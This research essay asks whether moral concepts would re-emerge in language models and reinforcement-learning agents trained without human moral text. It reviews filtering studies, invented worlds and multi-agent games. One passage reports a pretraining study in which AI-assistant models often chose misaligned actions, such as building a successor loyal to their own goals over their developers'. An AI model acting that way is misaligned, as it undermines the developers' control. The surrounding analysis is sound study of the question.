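### What all human corpora have in common

The comparison can't separate the effects of shared human circumstances from those of natural abstraction. Most of the writers in both corpora lived among farmers, in societies with property, marriage, markets, courts and armies. They needed to know who would repay a loan and who would run away in battle.

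The writers in both corpora also shared a social position. In both countries, most people who wrote books were educated men, and many had ties to the state or to religious institutions. Both models might therefore place rebellion near the bad end of the axis, but this agreement would result from who was able to write. Peasants in either country might have put some rebellions near the good end if they had left as much writing.

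Researchers could reduce this bias by giving more weight to court testimony, folk songs and private letters. TypewriterLM's corpus includes 39 million tokens of proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and labourers appeared as witnesses and defendants, though clerks and printers decided how to record their words. The records from both countries would describe only humans, even if they covered everyone who lived there.

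## Removing moral language and writing invented worlds

All human corpora describe people judging one another. To train on text without those judgments, researchers can try filtering moral material out of a human corpus or generating records of an invented world. The filtering experiments published so far removed text about AI, toxic language or particular grammatical constructions, and the invented worlds contain cities, planets and abstract symbols. These experiments give a fair idea of what would happen in a moral version, but none tests whether a moral concept re-emerges.

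### What a filter changes

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The corpora differed only in their text about AI. For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to flag documents about AI or about menacing non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000, and replaced the flagged documents, 9.3% of the main corpus, with others. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, such as building a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one loyal to its own. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the model trained on filtered text did so 31% of the time. On a second set of questions, drawn from a textbook, the rates were 40% and 22%.

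Each condition had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the difference. The filtered model's remaining preference matters more for a test of re-emergence. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model clearly favoured one side in situations that its corpus almost never described. The wording of the options may have contributed, but the model had probably also extended what it learned about loyalty and deceit among people, which remained in the corpus after filtering.

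Toxic language is more closely related to morality than AI is. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25%, and the researchers trained two models for each proportion. Probes separated toxic from harmless text slightly better at 25% than at 0%, and more attention heads did so very accurately.

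The toxic text also made the models easier to correct. Without intervention, the model trained with 10% 4chan text wrote more toxic continuations than the clean one (49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point scale). Li and colleagues then pushed the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. A weak push brought the 10% model down to 16.3, while a strong push brought the clean model down only to 19.8 and worsened its general predictions more. The benefit shrank in models trained with more than 10% 4chan text. An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), had found that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at recognising toxicity.

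Li and colleagues used a toy model to suggest why. It had to represent twelve features in only four dimensions, so their directions could not all be perpendicular. For each feature *i* with direction *vᵢ*, they measured its worst overlap with any other:

*entanglement of i = maximum over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|*

Even the most evenly spaced arrangement of twelve directions in four dimensions has an overlap of 0.43. In the trained models, ordinary features had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, but became less so as the researchers added examples.

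A moral filter could therefore leave a moral direction in place but mix it with unrelated ones. A researcher who found only a weak moral direction in the filtered model could not tell whether the concept was unnatural or merely rare in the training data. To check, they could filter an equally common non-moral subject, such as weather, just as thoroughly and measure how much less distinct its direction becomes. The moral filter would also have to be applied to the main corpus, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that assistant training rearranges moral structure but does not introduce it.

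### Rebuilding a concept from what the filter leaves

If software deleted every explicitly moral word from a corpus, including "wrong", "cruel", "guilty" and "deserve", a story could still tell how Tomas waited until dark and led the widow's goat out of its pen, how her brothers broke his fence the next morning, and how the baker then refused to sell him bread. To predict stories like this, a model has to learn which acts lead people to retaliate or refuse to trade. It can also learn from the fact that Tomas waited until dark, because characters hide some acts and not others. Thanks, apologies and returned favours provide similar information about other acts. A single variable summarising all these reactions would improve the model's predictions and would be very close to the concept the researchers had tried to remove.

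Replacing the deleted words with a blank can make this worse. If every moral word is replaced with the same blank, the blank appears wherever someone makes a moral judgment, and the model can learn it as a new word for moral subject matter.

The researchers could delete the reactions as well, but they would lose most fiction, history, law and news. A model trained on the remaining manuals and tables might fail a moral test because those texts contain almost nothing about people.

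Studies of grammar show how well models can learn a grammatical pattern from indirect evidence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) trained models from scratch on text with all sentences containing a particular construction removed, then tested them on that construction. The models usually judged it nearly as well as models trained on the full text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also found that removing direct examples had limited effects, which varied with the construction and the type of model. In a few cases, removing them seemed to improve results.

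Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, went on to identify the sentences that models learn from when direct examples are missing. They trained models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and used influence functions, which estimate how much a result depends on each training sentence without retraining the model every time. If *f* measures how badly the model does on a grammatical test, the estimate is:

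*f without sentence i − f ≈ qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / N*

Here *gᵢ* describes how small changes to the weights would affect the model's error on sentence *i*, and *q* describes how they would affect *f*. *H* describes the curvature of the average error as the weights change, and *N* is the number of sentences. A sentence matters if learning it moves the weights in a direction that improves the test result.

For each of 15 grammatical patterns, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the models. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences. The influential sentences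 resembled the pattern more in structure than in vocabulary. Their effect was also fairly specific to the pattern, since removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

Researchers could use the same method, instead of a list of moral words, to choose which sentences to remove. They could rank training sentences by how strongly they lead a model to predict thanks after one act and revenge after another, remove the most influential ones and retrain. If few of those sentences contained moral words, a word filter would have missed most of the evidence. Moral concepts may be harder to rebuild than grammatical ones, because every sentence follows grammatical rules but many involve no moral judgment.

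Filtering is much less effective when researchers adapt an existing model. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between a place called only "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document named the city, but the model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, because it had learned geography in its earlier training. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex structures. But an existing model has also learned a lot about morality, so it could fill in what a filter removed from the new text.

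If a model trained from scratch without moral words still had a moral axis, that would show the vocabulary isn't necessary. It would be only weak evidence against the shared-text explanation, because human authors would still have decided who gets thanked and who gets punished in the stories. The opposite result would be more informative. If the axis vanished while the stories of punishment and gratitude remained, and a control concept survived the same degree of filtering, the moral concept would seem to depend on people naming it, which would be hard to reconcile with the natural abstraction explanation.

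### Worlds whose variables the experimenter knows

Ramidi and Scharp propose simulations in which one virtual world produces several kinds of record, such as images, sounds and written descriptions, and researchers train a separate model on each. The researchers could add noise to one kind of record, or leave parts of the world out of another, to see when the common structure breaks down.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) built a small world of this sort from a flat map of 5,075 real cities. Its only records are lines of text, each stating a geometric fact computed by software, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" for the distance between two cities. The city numbers are random, and no line gives a city's location. Park trained six-layer models from scratch on seven kinds of fact, including distances, angles and compass directions. Models trained on only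 one kind could learn six of the seven, and a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from those models' activations.

Models trained on a single kind of fact arranged the cities very differently. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, for instance, while training on angles produced a sheet. Models trained on two or three kinds were much more alike, even when they shared no kind of fact, and their linear CKA reached about 0.85. Unrelated noise would score only about 0.05 with this many cities, so the inflation that affects small test sets is not a problem here.

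Two corpora can therefore share no type of content and still produce similar representations, provided that they describe the same world and each covers it broadly. A model trained on a narrow account could miss a concept that it would have learned from a broader account of the same world. If one chronicle of an invented society recorded only its trade and another only its feuds, models trained on them might represent the same dealings differently, for the same reason that Park's distance and angle models did. But Park's models all learned from one map, so the results can't show what happens when the worlds differ.

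Park also added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to a model trained on all seven kinds of fact. Further training on angles and compass directions placed them fairly well on the model's existing map. When the further training included distances, a probe's errors in locating the new cities were often nearly ten times as large. A model trained with these cities in its corpus from the start located them as accurately as any others. These results complicate the proposal to test whether a missing moral concept is natural by briefly training the model on examples of it. If a model trained without promises later learned about them badly, the form of the new examples might be the cause, so researchers should also train a fresh model with promises included from the start.

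*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) used a more abstract world, in which five hidden processes run side by side. At each step, software combines their outputs into one of 432 symbols, and nothing about the symbols reveals that there are five processes. A model could track every combination of the processes' states, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes ten. The trained models' activations varied mostly in about ten dimensions, with a separate, perpendicular set for each process. When the researchers linked the processes so that separate tracking lost information, models still began by tracking them separately and added dimensions only later.

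A model can predict accurately without having recovered the underlying variables. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' paths very accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. But after further training to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each set of solar systems. The model seems to have learned many local shortcuts instead of one general rule. A model of an invented society could likewise predict who gets punished in each village without any general concept of what the punished acts have in common.

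An ordinary probe can miss this problem, so Vafa and colleagues train the model further on many small datasets whose answers depend only on the world's true state, then examine how it answers new cases. A researcher could adapt this test by training a model on a few dozen invented acts, with arbitrary labels that depend only on how much harm each act does. A model that has learned harm as a general variable should give the same label to equally harmful acts that look quite different, such as diverting a stream and breaking a tool. If it labels new acts by village or by the type of object, it has learned something narrower.

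### What a punishment can teach

Consider a world in which half of all acts are harmful, and bystanders punish 90% of harmful acts and 10% of harmless ones. Overall, they punish half of all acts, so someone who knows nothing about an act has one bit of uncertainty about whether they will punish it. Learning whether the act was harmful leaves:

*h(0.9) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits*

Harm therefore carries 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits of information about punishment. Representing harm would help a model trained on records of this world predict punishment.

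In a second world, bystanders enforce caste rules. They punish 90% of the acts that break these rules and 10% of the acts that don't, and half of all acts break them. If harmful acts are no more likely than harmless ones to break the rules, then knowing whether an act breaks them provides the 0.53 bits of information about punishment, and knowing whether it is harmful provides none. But even a small accidental link would make harm informative again, for example if 60% of the acts that break caste rules were harmful, compared with 40% of other acts.

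| World | Harmful acts punished | Harmless acts punished | Information harm carries about punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment follows harm | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Punishment follows caste, unrelated to harm | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Punishment follows caste, slightly linked to harm | 58% | 42% | 0.02 bits |

Even in the last of these worlds, information about harm wouldn't improve the predictions of a model that tracked caste perfectly. But a model that hadn't yet learned the caste rules could use that information to gain the 0.02 bits, and a researcher might then report that the model had discovered morality by itself.

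In both worlds, the model learns whichever variable the designer made predictive. If learning to associate harm with punishment in the first world means that a moral concept has emerged, then a concept of caste purity has emerged in the second. *NormGym* (2026) is a grid world that closely resembles this example. A newcomer joins a community with a hidden rule and has to infer it from how the others behave and what they punish. The designers wrote rules about access, procedure and resource sharing that differ from familiar human norms, so that a learner can't succeed just by recalling what people usually forbid. A learner that can pick up arbitrary rules like these would also pick up a rule against harm, so its success in doing so isn't evidence that the rule is natural.

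A model might represent harm in the caste world too, because injured characters work more slowly and robbed ones go hungry, so a probe for harm could succeed in both worlds. The researcher also has to check whether the direction for harm lines up with the direction that predicts punishment. They should line up only in the first world. Both worlds also need accidents, such as rockfalls, to control for valence.

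A moral axis would be stronger evidence if the designer hadn't programmed the reactions to depend on harm. The designer could instead write separate rules: owners chase people who take their tools, buyers avoid sellers who have lied to them, and relatives seek revenge for injuries. No rule mentions harm in general. The results of Shai and colleagues suggest that a model would represent unrelated causes along separate directions. If it placed theft, lying and injury along a single direction, it might have learned that each leaves someone else worse off, which the designer never wrote down. But the rules would still have this feature in common, perhaps because the designer has human ideas about what makes people angry.

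Software could draw the rules at random to remove more of the designer's influence. In 200 random worlds, some communities would punish injury, some gifts and others walking north. If models learned an axis from harm to help only in the worlds where the draw had tied reactions to harm, the experiment would not support natural abstraction. But random rules can't show which reactions a society would settle on for itself. Testing that requires inhabitants who learn their own reactions, as agents can by trial and error.

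### When a language model writes the stories

The easiest way to produce a large corpus about an invented world is to describe the world to an existing language model and ask it for stories. The model learned from human writing, in which robbers tend to be sinister and their victims sympathetic. Even if told that the inhabitants care only about caste, the model may give a robber shifty eyes, have a bystander hesitate before punishing a harmless act, or end the story with a reconciliation. A second model trained on these stories could recover human morality from such details.

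Tice and colleagues' experiment suggests that model-written text can have a large effect. They had several language models write about 11 billion tokens of documents in which AI systems behave either well or badly, and added each kind to a different corpus, making up about 1% of its text. The documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the first set of questions, and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, for which the researchers had generated no documents. The documents about badly behaved AI had much less effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set and leaving it at 40% on the textbook questions.

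The timing of the favourable documents mattered as well as their quantity. In another version, the researchers added only 500 million tokens of them, less than 0.1% of all training text, at the very end of training. After the same assistant training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had received about ten times as much of this material throughout training.

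These documents were concentrated, with about 2,800 for each question in the first set, so a few stray adjectives in an invented story should matter less. But a language model would write the invented world's entire corpus, not 1% of it. The weak effect of the unfavourable documents also suggests that it may be hard to create a world with values opposed to ours. The effect was possibly weak because the writing models described bad conduct with disapproval, although the experiment didn't test this.

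Generating the text by fixed rules, as Park did, avoids the problem. Software draws each event from probabilities that the designer has listed and prints it in a standard form, perhaps "a17 takes grain from b42; c09 strikes a17". Using English words doesn't bring in their moral meaning, because a model trained from scratch starts with no meaning for any of them. If the designer swapped "strikes" and "thanks" throughout the corpus, the model would learn the same pattern under different names. Human morality could enter only through the rules, which anyone can read. The designer can also calculate how much knowing about a harm helps predict every later event, and confirm before training that it doesn't help at all where it shouldn't.

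The list of possible events can still bias the experiment. A designer who includes stealing and sharing, but not humming or facing the moon, has already decided which acts a society might care about. Adding many acts that no human society judges, and attaching reactions to some of them, would reduce this bias. Rule-generated text is also repetitive, so a model may learn quirks of the templates. Researchers also have to test the model in the same notation because it was trained on no other language.

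A compromise is to let rules decide everything that happens and use a language model only to vary the wording. The researchers can then test whether the wording reveals which acts are harmful. In the caste world, they would remove the description of each act and its victim's losses from the story, and train a classifier to guess from the remaining text whether the act was harmful. If the wording reveals nothing, the classifier should be right half the time. If it reaches 60%, the wording carries at least 0.03 bits about harm, more than the accidental link in the table, and a model trained on a million such stories would have ample opportunity to learn from it. For a first experiment with small models, fixed templates would be safer, since Park's models recovered a map of the world without training on any prose.

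## Agents that learn social behaviour without text

Agents trained together by reinforcement learning work out who punishes whom by trial and error, without any human writing, whereas in an invented world made of text the designer decides this. Researchers have used multi-agent reinforcement learning for nearly a decade to study cooperation, punishment and norms, but rarely to ask whether the agents form moral concepts.

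Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, describe such models as having two interlocking parts: a simulator that researchers design, and agents that learn inside it from scratch. Each agent is usually a neural network with random starting weights. At every step it receives a small image of its surroundings and assigns a probability to each possible action, such as moving, turning or firing a beam. The simulator works out what happens next and sends each agent a reward, which is simply a number. Training software then adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more probable. It tries to increase the agent's total future reward, counting later rewards for less:

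*r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …*

With *γ* = 0.99, a common setting, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of one that arrives now.

Agents trained without human text are still shaped by human design. People choose the rewards, the possible actions, the rules of the game and what each agent can see. An agent can't learn to punish others if it has no way to hurt them, and one that earns points for being fair will learn to be fair. Researchers therefore first need to establish how much of any apparently moral behaviour comes from the designers' choices.

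### Cooperation as a researcher's label

In a social dilemma, each individual gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if they all do so. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two games with this structure in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the rival leaves more apples for the attacker.

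After 40 million steps of training, agents had learned to fight over scarce food without being programmed to. They fired most where apples regrew slowly or where a hit kept the rival away for longer, and they mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are that close. Raising the bonus for a joint capture, or the distance that counted as joint, led to more joint captures. Some wolves learned to find each other before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

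Leibo and colleagues call both peaceful gathering and joint hunting "cooperation", but these behaviours have little in common. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in the game Gathering and more cooperative in the hunting game Wolfpack. The researchers explain that aiming at a moving rival is difficult, whereas an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player. Hunting together requires close attention to a partner. A peaceful gatherer may therefore have no internal representation of cooperation. The researchers also drew the line between cooperation and defection themselves, by choosing thresholds such as how often an agent could fire before it counted as a defector.

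Some experiments include the label in what the agents observe. The agents in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receive a list of ones and zeros showing whether each of four neighbours cooperated or defected in the previous step. A probe could easily find that distinction in their activations, but it would only be recovering information the designers had supplied.

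### Fairness written into the reward

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes. They adapted a formula from behavioural economics, in which agent *i* receives its own reward *rᵢ* minus two penalties:

*uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)*

Here *N* is the number of agents, *e* is an agent's recent reward, and the sums run over all the other agents. The researchers compare the penalty for falling behind others to envy and the penalty for getting ahead of them to guilt. Their best results came with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a recent reward of 10 and the other four have 2 each. The leader loses 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 points, while each of the others loses 5/4 × 8, or 10 points.

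The penalties were tested in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. Ordinary agents failed to keep the river clean. In groups of five agents with the guilt penalty, two cleaned it consistently and the group collected many more apples. In Harvest, apples regrow faster near other apples, and a completely stripped patch never recovers. A single agent with the envy penalty was enough to prevent overharvesting, because it fined the others 50 points at a time and lost one point itself for each fine. The group lost much of its reward to these fines.

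In another game, one player started with all the apples and could press a button to send the uneaten ones to another player in a separate room. A purely selfish agent would never press it. Agents with the guilt penalty pressed it significantly more often than ordinary agents.

This apparent generosity came from a human theory of fairness, expressed as a formula. The researchers also let every agent see the recent rewards of all the others, which would make inequality easy to probe for. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether agents could come to dislike inequality through simulated evolution, which would be much more interesting for a test of re-emergence. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a penalty for unfairness to the training objective, so the designers supply the concept there too.

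### Taboos that the environment supplies

In other experiments, agents learn to enforce a rule that researchers chose. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier manuscript of the *Spurious normativity* study, agents forage for berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth four points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the value of later berries falls to one point. By then the agent has usually eaten several others, so it has great difficulty working out which berry was responsible.

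Agents can also fire a punishing beam. The agent that uses it loses 20 points and the target loses 35. In some populations, the simulator changes the colour of any agent that eats the poisonous berry. Every agent except the offender can see this mark. An agent that hits a marked agent gains 15 points overall instead of losing 20.

Agents never learned to avoid the poison without the mark. When the mark was present, they first learned to hit marked agents and then to avoid the berry that caused the mark. Across 15 populations, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79).

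The best-known result comes from Köster and colleagues' experiment, when they added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had called such norms "silly rules" and found in simulations that groups with many of them were less likely to collapse, provided the rules imposed little burden. In the experiment, the silly rule gave agents more practice at punishing. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry more reliably, and in the middle of training their group earned more in total, despite the extra punishments.

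These agents learned to enforce taboos and comply with them, but the taboos themselves didn't emerge from training. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the rules and the reward for punishing violators. The rules weren't especially moral either. Eating the poisonous berry hurts only the eater, so the taboo against it is closer to prudence. An agent that hasn't learned the poison's effects also can't tell the useful taboo from the silly one. Hitting a marked agent earns 15 points, so the other agents might represent it much as they represent food.

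The researchers placed copies of an agent alone in an empty room with a single object. Agents from populations with taboos were slow to approach the forbidden berries, including the harmless one, although nobody was there to punish them. The agents were no longer learning, so habit would explain their caution without any respect for the rule itself. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who follow a norm because they fear punishment from people who find compliance rewarding in itself, and suggests measuring the difference by how strongly compliance depends on outside rewards. If the researchers let the agents go on learning without punishment, the agents would probably soon start eating the harmless berry, which is worth four points.

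### Norms whose content arose

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to showing a norm emerge. Each agent starts without a list of forbidden acts and trains a second network, a classifier, on every punishment in the group to predict whether the others would punish an agent in a given situation. An agent receives a small bonus for punishing someone whom its classifier predicts the group would punish, and usually a penalty twice as large for punishing anyone else.

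In one game, 16 agents can plant red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so the group does best if it settles on one. Half the agents get double reward from red berries, the other half get double from green, and none prefers blue. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave the planting to others.

Across 20 runs, groups with classifiers were more likely than groups of ordinary agents to converge on one colour, and they earned more on average. But some groups with classifiers converged on blue, which no agent wanted. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned this pattern and the bonus reinforced it.

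The content of these norms arose from the agents' interactions, but the researchers built in their form by dividing behaviour into approved and disapproved and giving the agents a motive to punish along with the group. Game theory already allows for the content to be arbitrary. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) draws on an account of norms as correlated equilibria, in which everyone acts on a shared signal and nobody gains by being the only one to ignore it. Drivers who stop at red lights are in such an equilibrium, and they would be equally safe if everyone stopped at blue lights instead.

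Classifiers in a society that plants red and one that plants blue would have the same social role but give opposite verdicts on planting, much like the populations Horgan and Timmons imagined. Their verdicts might still match on grey agents. Agents turn grey when they eat and stay grey until they plant again, so a grey agent has often left the planting to others. Vinitsky and colleagues found that their agents punished grey ones more than those that planted the dominant colour. If the classifiers in every society labelled grey agents as disapproved, whichever berry the society favoured, they would have converged on a rule against free-riding. Comparing classifiers from separate runs would test this. The comparison should include grey agents with no berries nearby, because the punishers may just be driving away competitors for food.

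The timing of such a test would matter. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped updating the classifiers partway through training, because groups that kept updating them did well at first and then declined. One possible reason is that once a group has suppressed a behaviour, its classifiers get no new examples of anyone being punished for it and stop classifying it as forbidden. Researchers who examined only fully trained agents might therefore miss a norm that had successfully suppressed a behaviour earlier in training.

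Agents can also develop social preferences that their designers did not reward. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) trained eight red agents and eight blue ones to collect coloured resources and then interact in pairs. A pair earned more when its two collections were more similar, and the agents' own colours did not affect the reward. The agents still came to prefer partners of their own colour, because they had more experience with those partners.

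This bias was strongest in agents that never met the other group, and also very strong when a wall let the groups see each other but not interact. It faded as agents gained experience with the other group, and disappeared when the layout of the environment made most encounters occur between agents of different colours.

People might well call the behaviour that results from this preference loyalty or prejudice, though nobody would call the preference itself a moral concept. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes that much of the way children enforce norms has a similarly simple basis. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, so a child who sees familiar behaviour feels good and is friendly to the person doing it, while unfamiliar behaviour has the opposite effect. If this is right, even punishing rule-breakers doesn't require an idea of wrongness.

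### Societies of language-model agents

Many recent experiments on emergent norms use language models as the agents. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that groups of language models can settle on a shared convention when individual models interact repeatedly. The group may favour one convention even when each model seems to have no preference when tested alone.

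These conventions are new, but the agents had already learned from human writing what a convention is and why people keep to one. Ashery and colleagues found that the results also held in models without fine-tuning, which rules out assistant training as the cause but not the original corpus. If a hundred such societies developed the same moral rule, shared training text would explain this as easily as it explains agreement between individual models.

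Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, studied societies of 12 language-model agents over 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, agents in groups of four received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four, so an agent got back only 0.4 of each point it contributed. The prompts gave some agents a more cooperative character than others.

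After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. The agents' answers to each question grew more alike over time, though they agreed more closely about what was typical. Asking the questions also raised average contributions in all four models, by between 0.58 and 1.39 points, because the answers became part of the agents' later prompts.

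Muralidharan and colleagues' main argument is that the same level of cooperation can come from shared expectations, self-interest or imitation, and that behaviour alone can't distinguish them. Their remedy is to ask the agents. A language model can answer a question about what is socially acceptable only because it has learned the phrase from people, and its training text probably included descriptions of public goods experiments. The argument still applies to agents that learn without text, but agents with no language can't be asked.

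Testing language-model agents on unfamiliar norms, like those in *NormGym*, doesn't remove the influence of text. A model that infers one of these norms hasn't simply remembered it, but it may well have used what it learned from text about how rules work, including that a punishment usually means someone has broken a rule.

### What researchers have found inside the agents

No published study appears to have trained probes for harm, fairness or blame on the activations of agents trained without text. Köster and colleagues use the word "probe", but for tests in which they put an agent alone in a room and watched what it did.

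The closest study is *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025). Its agents worked with partners of differing ability, and their networks carried a memory from one step to the next. The researchers trained linear probes to recover each partner's speed from this memory. Accuracy rose during an episode, as the agent saw more of its partner, and was highest in agents that had trained with many partners. It was lowest in agents that could not influence their partners' actions, even compared with agents that had trained with only one partner.

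The result concerns a partner's speed, which isn't a moral property, but it suggests when representations of moral properties might appear. A language model is trained to predict all the text in its corpus, including how strangers react to a theft. An agent trained on rewards benefits much less from representing things that don't affect its own decisions, so it is likely to represent whether others treat one another fairly only in an environment where that helps it decide what to do.

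Other recent work looks for different properties. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) searches for groups of allied agents by measuring how much information their activations share. The researchers created the alliances by linking the agents' rewards, and moved two agents to opposite sides partway through training. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) builds interpretable concepts into agents to explain their decisions, but these concepts concern the task at hand.

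Researchers could look for moral concepts in text-free agents with fairly little effort, because the agents are small and easy to test. The main memory in the agents of Köster and colleagues and of Vinitsky and colleagues has 128 units, while OLMo-2 1B has 2,048 activations at each layer. Researchers can also use a simulator to generate as many matched events as they need for a probe, without writing any sentences.

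### The donation game

A simple game shows which environments should give agents a use for moral concepts. In the donation game, an agent can pay a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*. Suppose that *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, and that the designer rewards each agent with its own points plus *w* times its partner's points. In a single encounter, helping pays if:

*w · b > c*

If *w* is 0.75, the partner's benefit is worth 2.25 to the agent, more than the 1 it loses by helping. The agent therefore gains by helping every time, without any norm, memory or threat. If *w* is 0.1, the benefit is worth only 0.3 and the agent does better by refusing. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, in which *w* measures how closely two animals are related. Full sisters have a relatedness of 0.75 among ants and bees and 0.5 among humans.

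Agents that care little about each other may still help if they expect to meet again. Suppose that two agents care only about their own points, and that after each round there is a probability *δ* of another. If both always help, each earns 3 − 1 = 2 points per round, for an expected total of 2 / (1 − *δ*). An agent that refuses while its partner helps earns 3 points at once. If the partner then never helps again, it earns nothing more. Continuing to help is at least as good when:

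*2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3*

Reciprocity can therefore sustain helping between selfish agents only if the chance of another round is at least one third. If the agents care slightly about their partners, with *w* at 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.24.

Meeting these conditions makes helping possible but doesn't guarantee that agents will learn it. Never helping each other is also stable, since neither agent gains by being the only one to help. Patience doesn't always encourage cooperation either. In both of Leibo and colleagues' games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more likely to defect. In Gathering, this was probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

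### Hive-like, reciprocal and solitary environments

Researchers could use these thresholds to build environments that differ in whether moral concepts would be useful. In every environment, agents would find food, suffer accidents such as rockfalls, and see what other agents do. Except in the solitary environment, they could also donate to one another or steal, with each theft taking three points from the victim and giving the thief one.

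| Environment | Weight on partner's reward | Chance of another round | Expected behaviour | Likely concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive-like | 0.75 | 0.9 | Helping everyone | Need, but not blame |
| Reciprocal | 0.1 | 0.9 | Helping those who help | Blame, and fairness if shares vary |
| Passing strangers | 0.1 | 0.1 | Stealing, no helping | Threat |
| Solitary | 0 | No encounters | Foraging alone | Good and bad for oneself |

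In the hive-like environment, the designer writes concern for others into the reward, as Hughes and colleagues did, so it would not be a discovery if the agents helped each other. What else they represent is more interesting. They should need to know who is hungry, because this affects how much good a donation does, but they should have little use for blame. Helping a nestmate is worth 2.25 whether or not that nestmate has ever helped anyone, so an agent would go on feeding one that never did. It would not steal from one either, since it would gain 1 and lose 2.25.

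Agents in the reciprocal environment have to remember who refused to help them. If some donations also fail by accident, perhaps because a rockfall blocks the path, an agent gains by learning to tell accidents from refusals. With a 0.9 chance of another round, a working partnership yields a further 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.9), or 18 points, on average. An agent loses those points if it ends the partnership over an accident, but it invites exploitation if it overlooks every refusal, so something close to blame would be useful.

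For a concept of fairness to emerge, the basic game needs another rule, because every donation in it is the same size. The designer could let one partner decide how to divide food the pair finds, and let the other leave for a new partner. How a partner divides food with others would then help an agent predict its own future share. In the hive, mostly the total would matter to an agent, so it would have little reason to track who got how much.

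The environment of passing strangers is a control for the reciprocal one. Both have the same possible actions and the same weight. They differ only in the chance of another round, which is well above the threshold in the reciprocal environment and well below it among strangers. If a representation of blame appeared only in the reciprocal environment, it would probably depend on repeated interaction.

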